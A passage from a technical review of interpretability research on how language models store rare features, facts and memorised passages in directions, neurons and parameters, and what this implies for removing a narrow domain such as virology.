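With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, *n*/Ē is 200 and its natural logarithm is 5.3, so *m*\* is about 50 × 5.3 = 265. The formula holds only up to a constant factor, which is approximately 1 for the activation strengths in these experiments. The trained networks represented all the features by the time their width reached 350, so the estimate is reasonably good.

At that width, about 29 features share each dimension. Further widening makes the overlaps smaller, and the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*, but no feature gets its own dimension. Guo and colleagues show that an arrangement without overlap is never the best one when features are rare, independent and more numerous than dimensions. A network with *m* orthogonal features can always add another by pointing it opposite an existing one. Representing the new feature lowers the loss in proportion to its frequency,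 Ē/*n*. Interference raises the loss in proportion to how often both features are active, (Ē/*n*)², which is much smaller when features are rare. Training may therefore leave features overlapping even when the model has enough room to represent them all.

When the features differed in frequency, the network represented them in order from most common to rarest, and needed more width to include them all. This resembles the threshold frequency for facts. Common features also each took up a larger fraction of a dimension and had less interference. In a wide enough network, a rare feature therefore has a direction, but it overlaps more with other features' directions than a common feature's does.

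Guo and colleagues measured this difference in space under a mild imbalance, where the most common feature was only about five times as frequent as the average. In the experiments that varied the imbalance, the *i*-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^ε. Features divided into represented and unrepresented ones for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2 this division disappeared, and the directions became steadily shorter as features became rarer. Shi and colleagues cite measurements that put the exponent for token frequencies in text near 1, so language may be close to the limit of the theory. If it is beyond that limit, rarer features would have gradually shorter directions, with no clear cut-off.

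Neurons may also serve several features when capacity is not scarce. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many dimensions as features. Random starting values sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and a training penalty that favors sparse activity then kept them there. A neuron that responds to both viruses and medieval law is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked capacity.

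### Features from the same domain

Most of this theory assumes that features are active independently of one another, which is far from true of features from the same domain. Two features that are each active on one token in 10,000 coincide on one token in 100 million if they are independent. Now suppose that both occur only in virology, that virology makes up 1% of the text, and that they are independent within it. Each is then active on one virology token in 100, so they coincide on one virology token in 10,000, or one token in a million overall, which is a hundred times as often as in the first case.

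Two features that each have overall frequency *p* and occur only in a domain with mixing ratio *q* coincide at a rate of *p*²/*q*. With *p* fixed, this rate rises as the domain gets smaller. At a mixing ratio of 0.25%, the two features would coincide 400 times as often as independent features of the same frequency.

Guo and colleagues argue that pointing two features in opposite directions causes a loss proportional to how often they are active together, and a gain proportional to how often the added feature is active. In the 1% example, the loss is about 1% of the gain if both features belong to virology and 0.01% if they are unrelated. Both are far better than dropping the feature, so the theory does not rule out overlap within a domain. But when both pairings are possible, training should pair a virology feature with an unrelated one, as the sharing argument implies. This is an inference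 from toy models, and nobody seems to have measured it in a language model.

Experiments by Elhage and colleagues partly support this. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were always active together. The network gave features in the same set almost orthogonal directions, so nearly all the overlap was between the sets. If the sets were virology and law, each virology feature would be well separated from the other virology features but would overlap with law features. In another test, the network placed features that were never active together in opposite directions.

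When Elhage and colleagues gave a network only two dimensions for three pairs of correlated features, it placed the members of each pair side by side. When the features were also active more often, the network merged some pairs into a single direction that represented their sum, so it no longer distinguished the features in those pairs.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) challenges the inference more strongly because it uses the statistics of real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. "Christmas" often occurs near "December", so interference from "December" that raises the network's output for "Christmas" usually improves the reconstruction. The network used such correlations by giving related words similar directions, which produced clusters of verbs, proper names and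 sports terms. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is standard in training language models, restored them at 800. Weight decay favors clusters because they need smaller weights than keeping every word separate and filtering out the interference.

Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have found similar clusters of related features in real language models. Their own experiment is less informative about rare domains because its vocabulary consisted of the most frequent words. They also counted two words as occurring together even if they were many sentences apart, which is a much looser link than two features being active on the same token.

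The two results are compatible if virology features point in similar directions to one another and the cluster as a whole overlaps with unrelated subjects. The details would then depend on the model's capacity. Guo and colleagues found that a network needed more width to represent all its features when they were active in bursts, with many at once in some inputs and few in others. They treated all features alike and did not group them into domains, but text about a technical subject presumably produces bursts of this kind.

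### What overlap means for removal

Overlapping directions can be nearly orthogonal, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. With 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared cosine between two directions is about 0.003, equivalent to an angle of 87 degrees. When Guo and colleagues forced all directions to have the same length, their trained networks reached this minimum in every case they tested.

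Deleting a single direction from such a network would do little harm, because it would remove only about 0.3% of the squared length of every other feature's direction, on average. Deleting a whole domain would do much more. If 100 of the 10,000 features belong to virology and their directions span 100 dimensions, deleting those dimensions removes about 28% of the squared length of the other directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that modifying one overlapping feature inevitably perturbs others.

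The damage depends on how the domain's features are arranged. If they form a cluster, as in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, they might span only 20 dimensions, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 6%. A developer could also limit the damage by subtracting a virology feature only from texts in which it is active, but this requires a reliable way to detect the feature.

Directions also account for only part of a model's knowledge. One direction in the residual stream might indicate that a text is about the Tarnby virus, but the link from the virus to 1974 is stored in weights that map that direction to another. Toy networks trained only to reproduce their input contain no such links. If a developer removed the direction but left those weights intact, a little further training might restore access to the fact.

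Computing with features can also require a wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. The width needed to represent *d* of them grows only with the logarithm of *d*. Computing *d* new features from existing ones requires a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of *d*, if the network has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, and its weights must be able to implement any computation from a certain large family. This lower bound doesn't apply to a network built for one particular computation. Still, it suggests that a model could have plenty of directions for a rare domain but too few weights to compute with them.

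Networks do not always learn to share neurons between computations, even when they have fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the experiment does not show which result to expect from them. It does show that findings about shared directions may not carry over to shared neurons.

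### Evidence from language models

The evidence from trained language models is indirect because nobody knows their full list of features. One approach is to measure how loss changes with model width. If a model represents all its features and their overlaps cause much of the remaining error, its loss should fall roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) fitted the losses of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues regard this as support for a connection but note that it doesn't identify the cause. Other mechanisms could give a similar exponent.

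Another approach is to estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used such dictionaries to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents per neuron. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. But the measure weights each direction by its total activation, so rare features hardly affect it.

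Sparse autoencoders also tend to miss rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that the average training update for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active, so the autoencoder learns rare features more slowly, though larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features of varying frequency. The best type recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

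Overlap and co-occurrence make features even harder to recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that a feature that shares its space with many others appears weaker in the autoencoder's output than it is, and may vanish. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used artificial features that systematically occurred together. None of 200 trained autoencoders recovered the full set of features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. The dictionary entry closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery.

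A test on a real model gives a more favorable result. Autoencoders sometimes show absorption, where the entry for a general property stays inactive because a more specific entry has taken over some of its cases. For example, the entry for "begins with S" might stay inactive on the word "short". (This is unrelated to a domain's own parameters absorbing unlabelled text.) *C²R* (2026) measured absorption for the 26 letters in Gemma-2-2B, using an autoencoder trained with an added penalty meant to reduce it. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%, no worse than those of common letters like C and S. However, Q and J begin everyday words such as "question" and "just", so these features are probably far more common than most features specific to virology.

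A model may represent many more virology features than a developer finds in an autoencoder's dictionary. The features the developer finds are probably the most common ones, which, according to Guo and colleagues' theory, have the most space and the least interference. Testing only those features could therefore make the domain look easier to separate than it is.

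## Whether rare tokens and single facts have their own neurons

In this section, capacity means neurons, because researchers can list a language model's neurons and switch them off one at a time, while nobody can list all its features. Experiments have found neurons with strong effects on rare tokens, on single facts and on whole types of fact, but very few of these experiments compare rare facts with common ones.

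### Neurons that influence rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, measured how much each neuron in a model's last MLP layer affects the prediction of infrequent tokens. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on 25,088 tokens of web text, and counted a token as rare if it was a correctly spelled English word in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. To test neuron *i*, they replaced its activation *n*ᵢ with its average value *n̄*ᵢ. This changes the model's final hidden state *x* to

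*x̃* = *x* + (*n̄*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron's influence is the average size of the resulting change in loss:

Δloss(*i*) = average of |*L*(*x*) − *L*(*x̃*)|

The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a neuron can score highly whether it helps or hinders the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li found neurons of both kinds.

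They then ranked the neurons by influence. In the middle of the ranking, influence follows a power law, log Δloss ≈ −κ log(rank) + β, where κ and β are constants. The top 1.7% of neurons have more influence than this line predicts and form a plateau. Among the bottom 87.4%, influence drops much faster with rank and is very small. The plateau was absent early in training, developed gradually, and was most pronounced at the late checkpoints.

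Later that year, Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, repeated the ranking with a stricter definition of rarity. They excluded the very rarest tokens, which gave erratic results, and used the least frequent 15% of the rest. Around 1% of neurons again formed a plateau. When they ranked neurons by their effect on the more common tokens instead, the plateau disappeared. This is decent evidence that models handle rare tokens differently, but it doesn't show that the plateau neurons do nothing else. A neuron could strongly affect both groups of tokens, and the two rankings don't measure how much turning off the plateau neurons raises the loss on common tokens.

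In the second study, Liu, Wang and Li also tested whether these neurons form a separate module. They built a network in which two neurons are linked more strongly the more information their activations share, and scored how cleanly it divides into groups. The plateau neurons scored between 0.27 and 0.39 and random neurons between 0.15 and 0.19, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. They conclude that the neurons are spread out. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports, since the plateau neurons scored higher in every model and the test may have been too weak to confirm the difference. The plateau neurons also tend to be active together. In Pythia-1.4B, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in their activity was 74% of the number of neurons, compared with 89% for random ones.

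The evidence on attention is clearer, and it suggests that rare tokens reach the plateau neurons through ordinary attention, with no route of their own. In the layers just before the last MLP, attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. Removing the most influential attention head changed the plateau neurons' activations no more than removing a random head did, but removing all the heads in a layer lowered those activations by 45% to 50%. All these tests concern the end of the network, so they could not have detected a module for rare tokens in earlier layers.

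Even a perfectly separate group of rare-token neurons would not be dedicated to virology. Rare tokens include pieces of virus names, obscure surnames, heraldic terms and names for parts of a sailing ship, and switching the neurons off would affect all of them. These neurons may have a very general function. Liu, Wang and Li build on work by Stolfo and colleagues (2024), who found neurons that adjust the scores of tokens according to their frequency. Such a neuron could raise or lower the probability of uncommon words as a group, while the knowledge of which uncommon word is correct is stored elsewhere in the network.

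Rare domains also consist mostly of common tokens. Even the sentence reporting the Tarnby virus's discovery in a bank vole may contain no rare token.

### Attributing a fact to neurons

Single facts are closer to what a developer wants to remove. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for them in a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. The model had to fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Let *P* be the probability of the correct answer and *w̄* a neuron's usual activation on that prompt. The method raises the neuron from zero to *w̄* and adds up the effect on *P* along the way:

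Attr(*w*) = *w̄* ∫₀¹ (∂*P*(α*w̄*)/∂*w*) dα

If nothing else changes, the integral equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording instead of the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used an average of 8.6 wordings for each relation, such as "capital of" or "place of birth". For each prompt, they picked out the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score, then kept those that most of the fact's prompts had in common. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09.

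The figure of about four neurons per fact is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The overlaps between facts are more informative, but they are not good evidence for dedicated neurons. Two facts picked at random seldom share a neuron, yet a typical neuron on the list probably serves several facts. The dataset has 27,738 facts, and the model has 36,864 neurons. At 4.13 neurons per fact, there are about 115,000 pairings of a fact with a neuron, so the average neuron would serve about three facts even if every neuron took part. Most of the neurons found were in the top layers, which raises the number of facts per neuron there.

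Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen just for high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but the correct answer keeps most of its probability without them.

Dai and colleagues had more success with whole relations. For each of four relations, they erased the output weights of the 20 neurons most often linked to its facts. This doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers, on places of birth and raised it by 1% on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%. They did not sort facts or relations by frequency.

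### Objections to the attribution method

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off such neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model ranked first, and Niu and colleagues consider the effect on facts equally unsatisfactory. The attribution patterns also followed superficial cues such as how often words occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

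For removing a fact, whether such a pattern counts as knowledge matters less than whether deleting it removes every way of reaching the answer. A neuron that links "Tarnby" to "vole" might contribute to the answer for one phrasing of the question but not another. Niu and colleagues found something similar with a related technique that changes a fact by rewriting MLP weights. The changes often failed to carry over to the reversed statement (from a capital to its country) or to synonyms such as "tooth pain" for "toothache".

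Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested the effect of wording directly. They took 1,000 facts, had another model reword each one four times, and ran the attribution method on all five versions in the model GPT-J. The neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37%. (A memorised passage escapes this difficulty, because it has only one wording.) They also compared the located neurons with random ones:

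| Change to the neurons | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling activations raised the correct answer's probability | 85% of facts | 72% of facts |
| Zeroing activations lowered the correct answer's probability | 72% of facts | 83% of facts |

Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that individual knowledge can't be localised. The comparison with random neurons is weak support because it counts only the direction of each change, so a neuron that lowers a probability by a thousandth counts as much as one that halves it. Dai and colleagues had found a large difference in the size of the changes, though against a different baseline. The low overlap between the neurons found for different wordings of a fact is better evidence. It shows that the method doesn't reliably find a fact's neurons, but a better method might.

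In the same study, Huang, Liu and colleagues had more success finding neurons for kinds of data. They averaged the attribution scores over many examples of one kind, such as mathematical word problems, emotional messages or code, and selected the neurons with extreme averages, which they call commonality neurons. When they ran the method on each half of the mathematics dataset, the two sets overlapped by 96% in Llama-2-7B. Across five datasets and three models, the overlap ranged from 84% to 98%, and each set contained less than 0.3% of the MLP neurons. Switching off the neurons for emotional messages lowered the model's accuracy on such messages from 17.6% to 3.4%, while switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed it.

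This stability sounds promising for removing virology, which is more like a kind of data than a single fact, but much of it probably comes from averaging. Noise cancels out over hundreds of examples, but not when the method runs on one sentence at a time. The neurons are also far from dedicated. Switching off the mathematics neurons lowered accuracy on emotional messages by 16 percentage points and on film reviews by 37. (Accuracy on mathematics couldn't fall, because the model scored zero to begin with.) Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap of about 40% between the mathematics and emotion neurons to skills that both datasets require, such as comprehension. Their method therefore seems to find general abilities, and they did not test it on a rare subject.

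### One fact in several tasks

A model may also use different parts of its network to answer different kinds of question about the same fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B and tested each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model could already recall a fact in one format but not in another format it had learned to handle. If the model drew on a single store, the fact should have been available in both.

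That figure is partly due to a lenient standard, which counted a format as learned once the model could recall a quarter of the facts in it. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model hadn't fully learned the format, not because it stored the facts separately. A statistical test on the same model avoids this problem. If facts differed only in how well the model knew them, and formats only in difficulty, the log-probability of a correct answer would be the sum of a fact term and a format term. But Elhelo and colleagues found that particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance in the final model.

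They then searched four other models for the parts responsible. For each combination of fact and task, they used a program to find the fewest neurons and attention heads that could be switched off to destroy the model's answer, while preserving other facts in the same task and the same fact in other tasks. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task, and by at most 8% elsewhere. The parts selected for different tasks hardly overlapped, even when the program was free to reuse them.

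Elhelo and colleagues' result conflicts with the claim that individual facts can't be localised, but the study behind that claim used attribution, which scores each neuron separately. Elhelo and colleagues searched directly for a combination of neurons whose removal is selective, and a large network may contain such a combination even if nothing in training assigned the fact to it. The selectivity also appeared on held-out wordings and facts, but the search covered only well-known facts, and they measured damage only to closely related material. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer could delete a hundred virology facts this way without harming anything else.

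Storing a fact separately for each task would make it harder to remove in any case. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about landmarks directly, it lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy if the parts it used for that task were switched off. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it lost only 12% to 30%, apparently because the reasoning also drew on parts used for other tasks. If a developer removed the Tarnby fact from direct answers, the model might still reach "bank vole" by reasoning. A rare fact could have fewer separate encodings because it appears in fewer contexts during training, but that is a guess.

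### Neurons for popular entities

The most striking evidence for dedicated neurons concerns people and places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond strongly to one entity across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 lowered a normalised score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular entities, 131 had a neuron that passed this kind of test. Obama's neuron was usually the same when his name was misspelled.

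Yona and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the name in a question with "X" and activating the entity's neuron at that position. For questions the model could answer with the name present, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron.

These neurons are less exclusive than the Obama example suggests. One neuron was the top candidate for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is more drastic than deleting the neuron, because it reverses the neuron's usual output and may push the model away from the right answer. In other model families the effects were weaker and less consistent.

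Rare entities probably can't all have such neurons. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers, which contain about 114,000 neurons in this model, far fewer than the millions of subjects with articles in English Wikipedia. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features kept their own neurons longest as space ran short, which suggests that famous names would too. Obama would then be among the entities most likely to have a neuron, and the Tarnby virus among the least likely.

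### Fact frequency and relation neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the one direct test of frequency in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They examined 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They scored each neuron by how well its output distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000. They counted every output of the three weight matrices in each MLP as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition. The smaller model has 835,584 such neurons, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of them.

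For most relations, switching off these neurons clearly lowered accuracy on 50 other facts with the same relation but different subjects, so the neurons must contribute to the relation in general. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons for different relations are only partly separate. Those for a star's constellation also affected answers to questions about which continent a landmark is on. In some cases, switching off one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another relation, as one would expect if overlapping representations interfere.

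Only some facts survived the loss of all 3,000 neurons. To find out why, Liu, Chen and colleagues estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. In most relations, the surviving facts were more frequent on average than the lost ones. The exceptions were three relations in the smaller model and two in the larger, where one other relation could not be compared because none of its facts survived. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

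This evidence is modest. Llama 2's training data are not public, so Dolma is a stand-in, and a few very frequent facts can dominate an average. Guessing may also affect the result. A damaged model that answers "the United States" for every landmark will get some right, and these will tend to be facts that many documents mention.

If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Rare facts may depend more on components shared by all facts with the same relation, while frequent facts can also be recalled through components of their own. Or the model may store rare facts more weakly, so that any damage of this kind is enough to stop it recalling them. Liu, Chen and colleagues favor something like the second explanation, suggesting that the model memorises frequent facts more robustly.

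Counting right and wrong answers can't show whether a rare fact depends more on the relation neurons than a frequent fact does, or whether its answer just had a smaller lead to begin with. Suppose that switching off the relation neurons lowers the correct answer's score by 2 points for every fact. The model still gets a frequent fact right if the correct answer led its nearest rival by 5 points, but it gets a rare fact wrong if the correct answer led by only 1 point, even though both facts depend equally on the relation neurons.

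Weak storage seems the more likely explanation, because it requires only the well-supported link between frequency and recall. Another result from the study also fits it. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model lost 103 more facts when the number of neurons switched off rose from 1,000 to 3,000. When Liu, Chen and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, the model lost 25 of those facts. So most of them failed because damage accumulated, not because they depended on particular neurons among the additional 2,000. But since all the neurons belonged to the relation being tested, this doesn't rule out a heavier dependence on shared neurons.

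A researcher could separate the explanations by measuring how far each answer's score falls instead of whether the answer changes. If the scores of rare facts fall further than those of frequent facts that started with the same lead, rare facts depend more on the shared neurons. If the scores fall equally, rare facts are lost more often only because their answers start with smaller leads. Without that test, losing a rare fact after an ablation is poor evidence that the ablated neurons stored it. Deleting neurons that matter for many facts may change the answer about the Tarnby virus first because that answer had only a small lead.

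## Where memorised passages are stored

Memorised passages are easier to study than facts because researchers can count a passage's exact copies in the training data and compare the model's output with the original. Researchers usually test whether a passage is extractable, meaning that a model given the first part, for instance 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly when it always chooses the most probable token. In this section, capacity means parameters, either individual weights or directions that combine many weights.

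### Earlier searches for memories

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and gave a tenth of the training images a random wrong label. A network can learn such a label only by memorising the image. They then switched off the most important neurons for one image at a time until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. In both cases the neurons were scattered over several layers.

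A mislabelled image could depend on few neurons without having any dedicated to it. The network's answer for that image may change after fewer removals because its lead over the alternatives was smaller, as may also happen with rare facts. The removals did less harm to other training images when the target was mislabelled, but removing 5 neurons should do less harm than removing 16 whatever the label. The network also learned the wrong labels in parameters that the other images affected. For most of the time it was memorising the mislabelled images, their average gradient pointed in nearly the opposite direction to that of the correctly labelled images in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75.

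Maini and colleagues then trained networks to store memorised examples in separate neurons, using a method they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer were always active. Each training image also had a few extra neurons that were active only when the network trained on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra neurons. Accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Many of the correctly labelled images that the network now misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Training can therefore make a network keep memories in reserved neurons, although ordinary training does not necessarily do so. A later method called memorisation sinks applies the idea to language models.

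In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) first checked whether existing methods can find a memory whose location is known. They trained a random 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons to memorise a sentence about something new, such as a coronavirus variant, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The best of five methods prunes as many neurons as it can while keeping the sentence memorised, and treats the remaining neurons as its location. In three of four models, the top 0.5% of neurons by this method included over 80% of the neurons that had been trained.

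The same method was less selective for passages that models memorised during pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it picked for a passage lowered the share of correctly predicted tokens in that passage by 57.7 percentage points. The share in other memorised passages fell by 14.7 points, compared with 0.2 points when random neurons were switched off. In GPT-2 XL, much of the damage was to related text. Removing one mailing address impaired recall of other addresses, and similar damage spread among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The method's success with the planted sentences makes sharing more plausible, although planted memories may be easier to find than natural ones.

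Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, examined 442 memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Changing one distinctive word in the first half of a paragraph could disrupt the model's recitation of the rest. In one case, replacing "email" with a random token cut the correctly recited stretch from 50 tokens to 5. One attention head in an early layer seemed especially involved, and it attended more to rarer tokens (a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency). Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

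This head attends to the rarest words of any paragraph, including paragraphs that are common in the dataset, so its attention to rare tokens doesn't show that it is reserved for rare material. The most frequent paragraph in the dataset occurred 40,382 times. If the signature idea is right, the head's role is closer to looking up memorised passages than to storing them.

### How other training text erodes a memory

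According to the isolation argument, knowledge survives in parameters that other text seldom changes. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined this process for memorised passages by measuring which updates strengthen a memory and which weaken it.

Each update to a model's parameters is a sum of parts. Every text in the batch contributes one, and so does weight decay. Another part comes from momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. Let *u* be one of these parts, which the training program subtracts from the parameters. Its effect on the loss for a passage *x* is

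Δ*L*(*x*) = −‖Φ(*x*)‖ · ‖*u*‖ · cos(Φ(*x*), *u*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. Its length, ‖Φ(*x*)‖, is the passage's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss depends on the parameters. ‖*u*‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive if the update lowers the passage's loss, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if the two directions are perpendicular. If the sensitivity is 2 and the update has size 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006, and an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.002.

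Adding up these effects over all parts gives the exact change in loss. For Pythia, Eichin and colleagues had to approximate, because its developers had not published the internal state of the optimiser, the program that computes the updates. They simulated one update without momentum at each saved checkpoint, using a batch of ordinary text with the passages added.

Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 passages for each model, excluding computer code and repetitive text. They report mainly on the version with 1 billion parameters. Two groups contain passages the model has memorised, divided according to a distinction by Prashanth and colleagues between recited passages, which appeared more than five times in training, and recollected passages, which appeared at most five times. The other two groups are controls that the model has not memorised.

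| Group | Copies in training | Memorised | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with other text's updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative |
| Recollected | at most 5 | yes | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Frequent control | more than 5 | no | about 0.18 | near zero |
| Rare control | at most 5 | no | about 0.18 | near zero |

For recited passages, alignment with the updates from other text turned negative around step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. This means other text kept undoing part of what the model had learned about these passages, mainly in the lowest four layers. Weight decay had a similar effect, and each new copy of a passage restored what was lost. Recollected passages showed no such loss on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that these memories lie in a part of the parameter space roughly orthogonal to the other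 updates, which would explain why a few copies are enough.

The erosion was weaker in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same trend with rare artificial tasks, so there is now evidence from two different kinds of material that larger models overwrite rare material less.

### From orthogonal to dedicated

The two control groups count against the conclusion that recollected passages have dedicated capacity. Recollected passages are rare, are not disturbed by other updates, and persist, as the isolation argument predicts. But the control groups' alignment with other updates was also near zero, although the model had not memorised them. Near-zero alignment is expected by default, since two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Only the recited group departed from this default.

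Like the recited passages, the frequent controls had more than five copies, but they showed no erosion, so frequency alone does not cause it. Erosion may instead occur when the model has learned a continuation that ordinary text makes less likely. For example, a model that has memorised a legal notice word for word assigns almost no probability to other reasonable wordings, and training on ordinary text shifts some probability back to them.

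As with those artificial tasks, perpendicular updates can still change the same weights. If one text changes two weights by (+1, +1) and another changes them by (+1, −1), the changes are perpendicular, but both texts have altered both weights. Setting either weight to zero could then harm performance on both texts. In addition, Eichin and colleagues measured alignment with the combined update from a whole batch, in which the updates from individual texts could cancel out. A low alignment means that further training on ordinary text will, on average, have little effect on the memorised passage. It does not show how deleting the passage would affect ordinary text, which is what matters for removal.

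Recollected passages were more aligned with their own updates than the controls were (0.25 compared with 0.18). With the simplest training rule, this alignment would be practically 1 for every passage, because the update would point along the passage's own gradient. It is lower here because the optimiser takes smaller steps for parameters that have recently had large gradients. The difference between the groups therefore reflects how a passage's gradient is distributed across parameters with large and small recent gradients, but it doesn't show that any parameters are dedicated to the passage.

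### Are recollected passages really memories?

A passage that needs very little storage would also be hard to erase. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the infrequent training passages a 6-billion-parameter model could recite "tend to be easily completed text". If general knowledge of English supplies most of a passage, the model stores little that training on other text could erase.

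Carlini and colleagues also measured how much text a model can complete without having trained on it. They gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of passages from the Pile, a large public dataset it had not trained on. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, most of which should have few copies, it correctly produced the last 50 tokens 2% of the time. GPT-J, a larger model trained on the Pile, did so 7% of the time. If GPT-J can complete everything that GPT-2 XL can, then over a quarter of its apparent memories (2 out of 7) required no training on the Pile. The true share could be lower, because GPT-2's training data came from the web and may have contained some of the same passages.

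The timing in Eichin and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the loss was lower on recollected passages than on the controls. If the text came in random order, a passage with five copies had about a 5% chance of having appeared by then, so exact copies can't explain most of the early gap. Either these passages were easier to predict from the start, or the training data contained near-copies that the count of exact copies missed.

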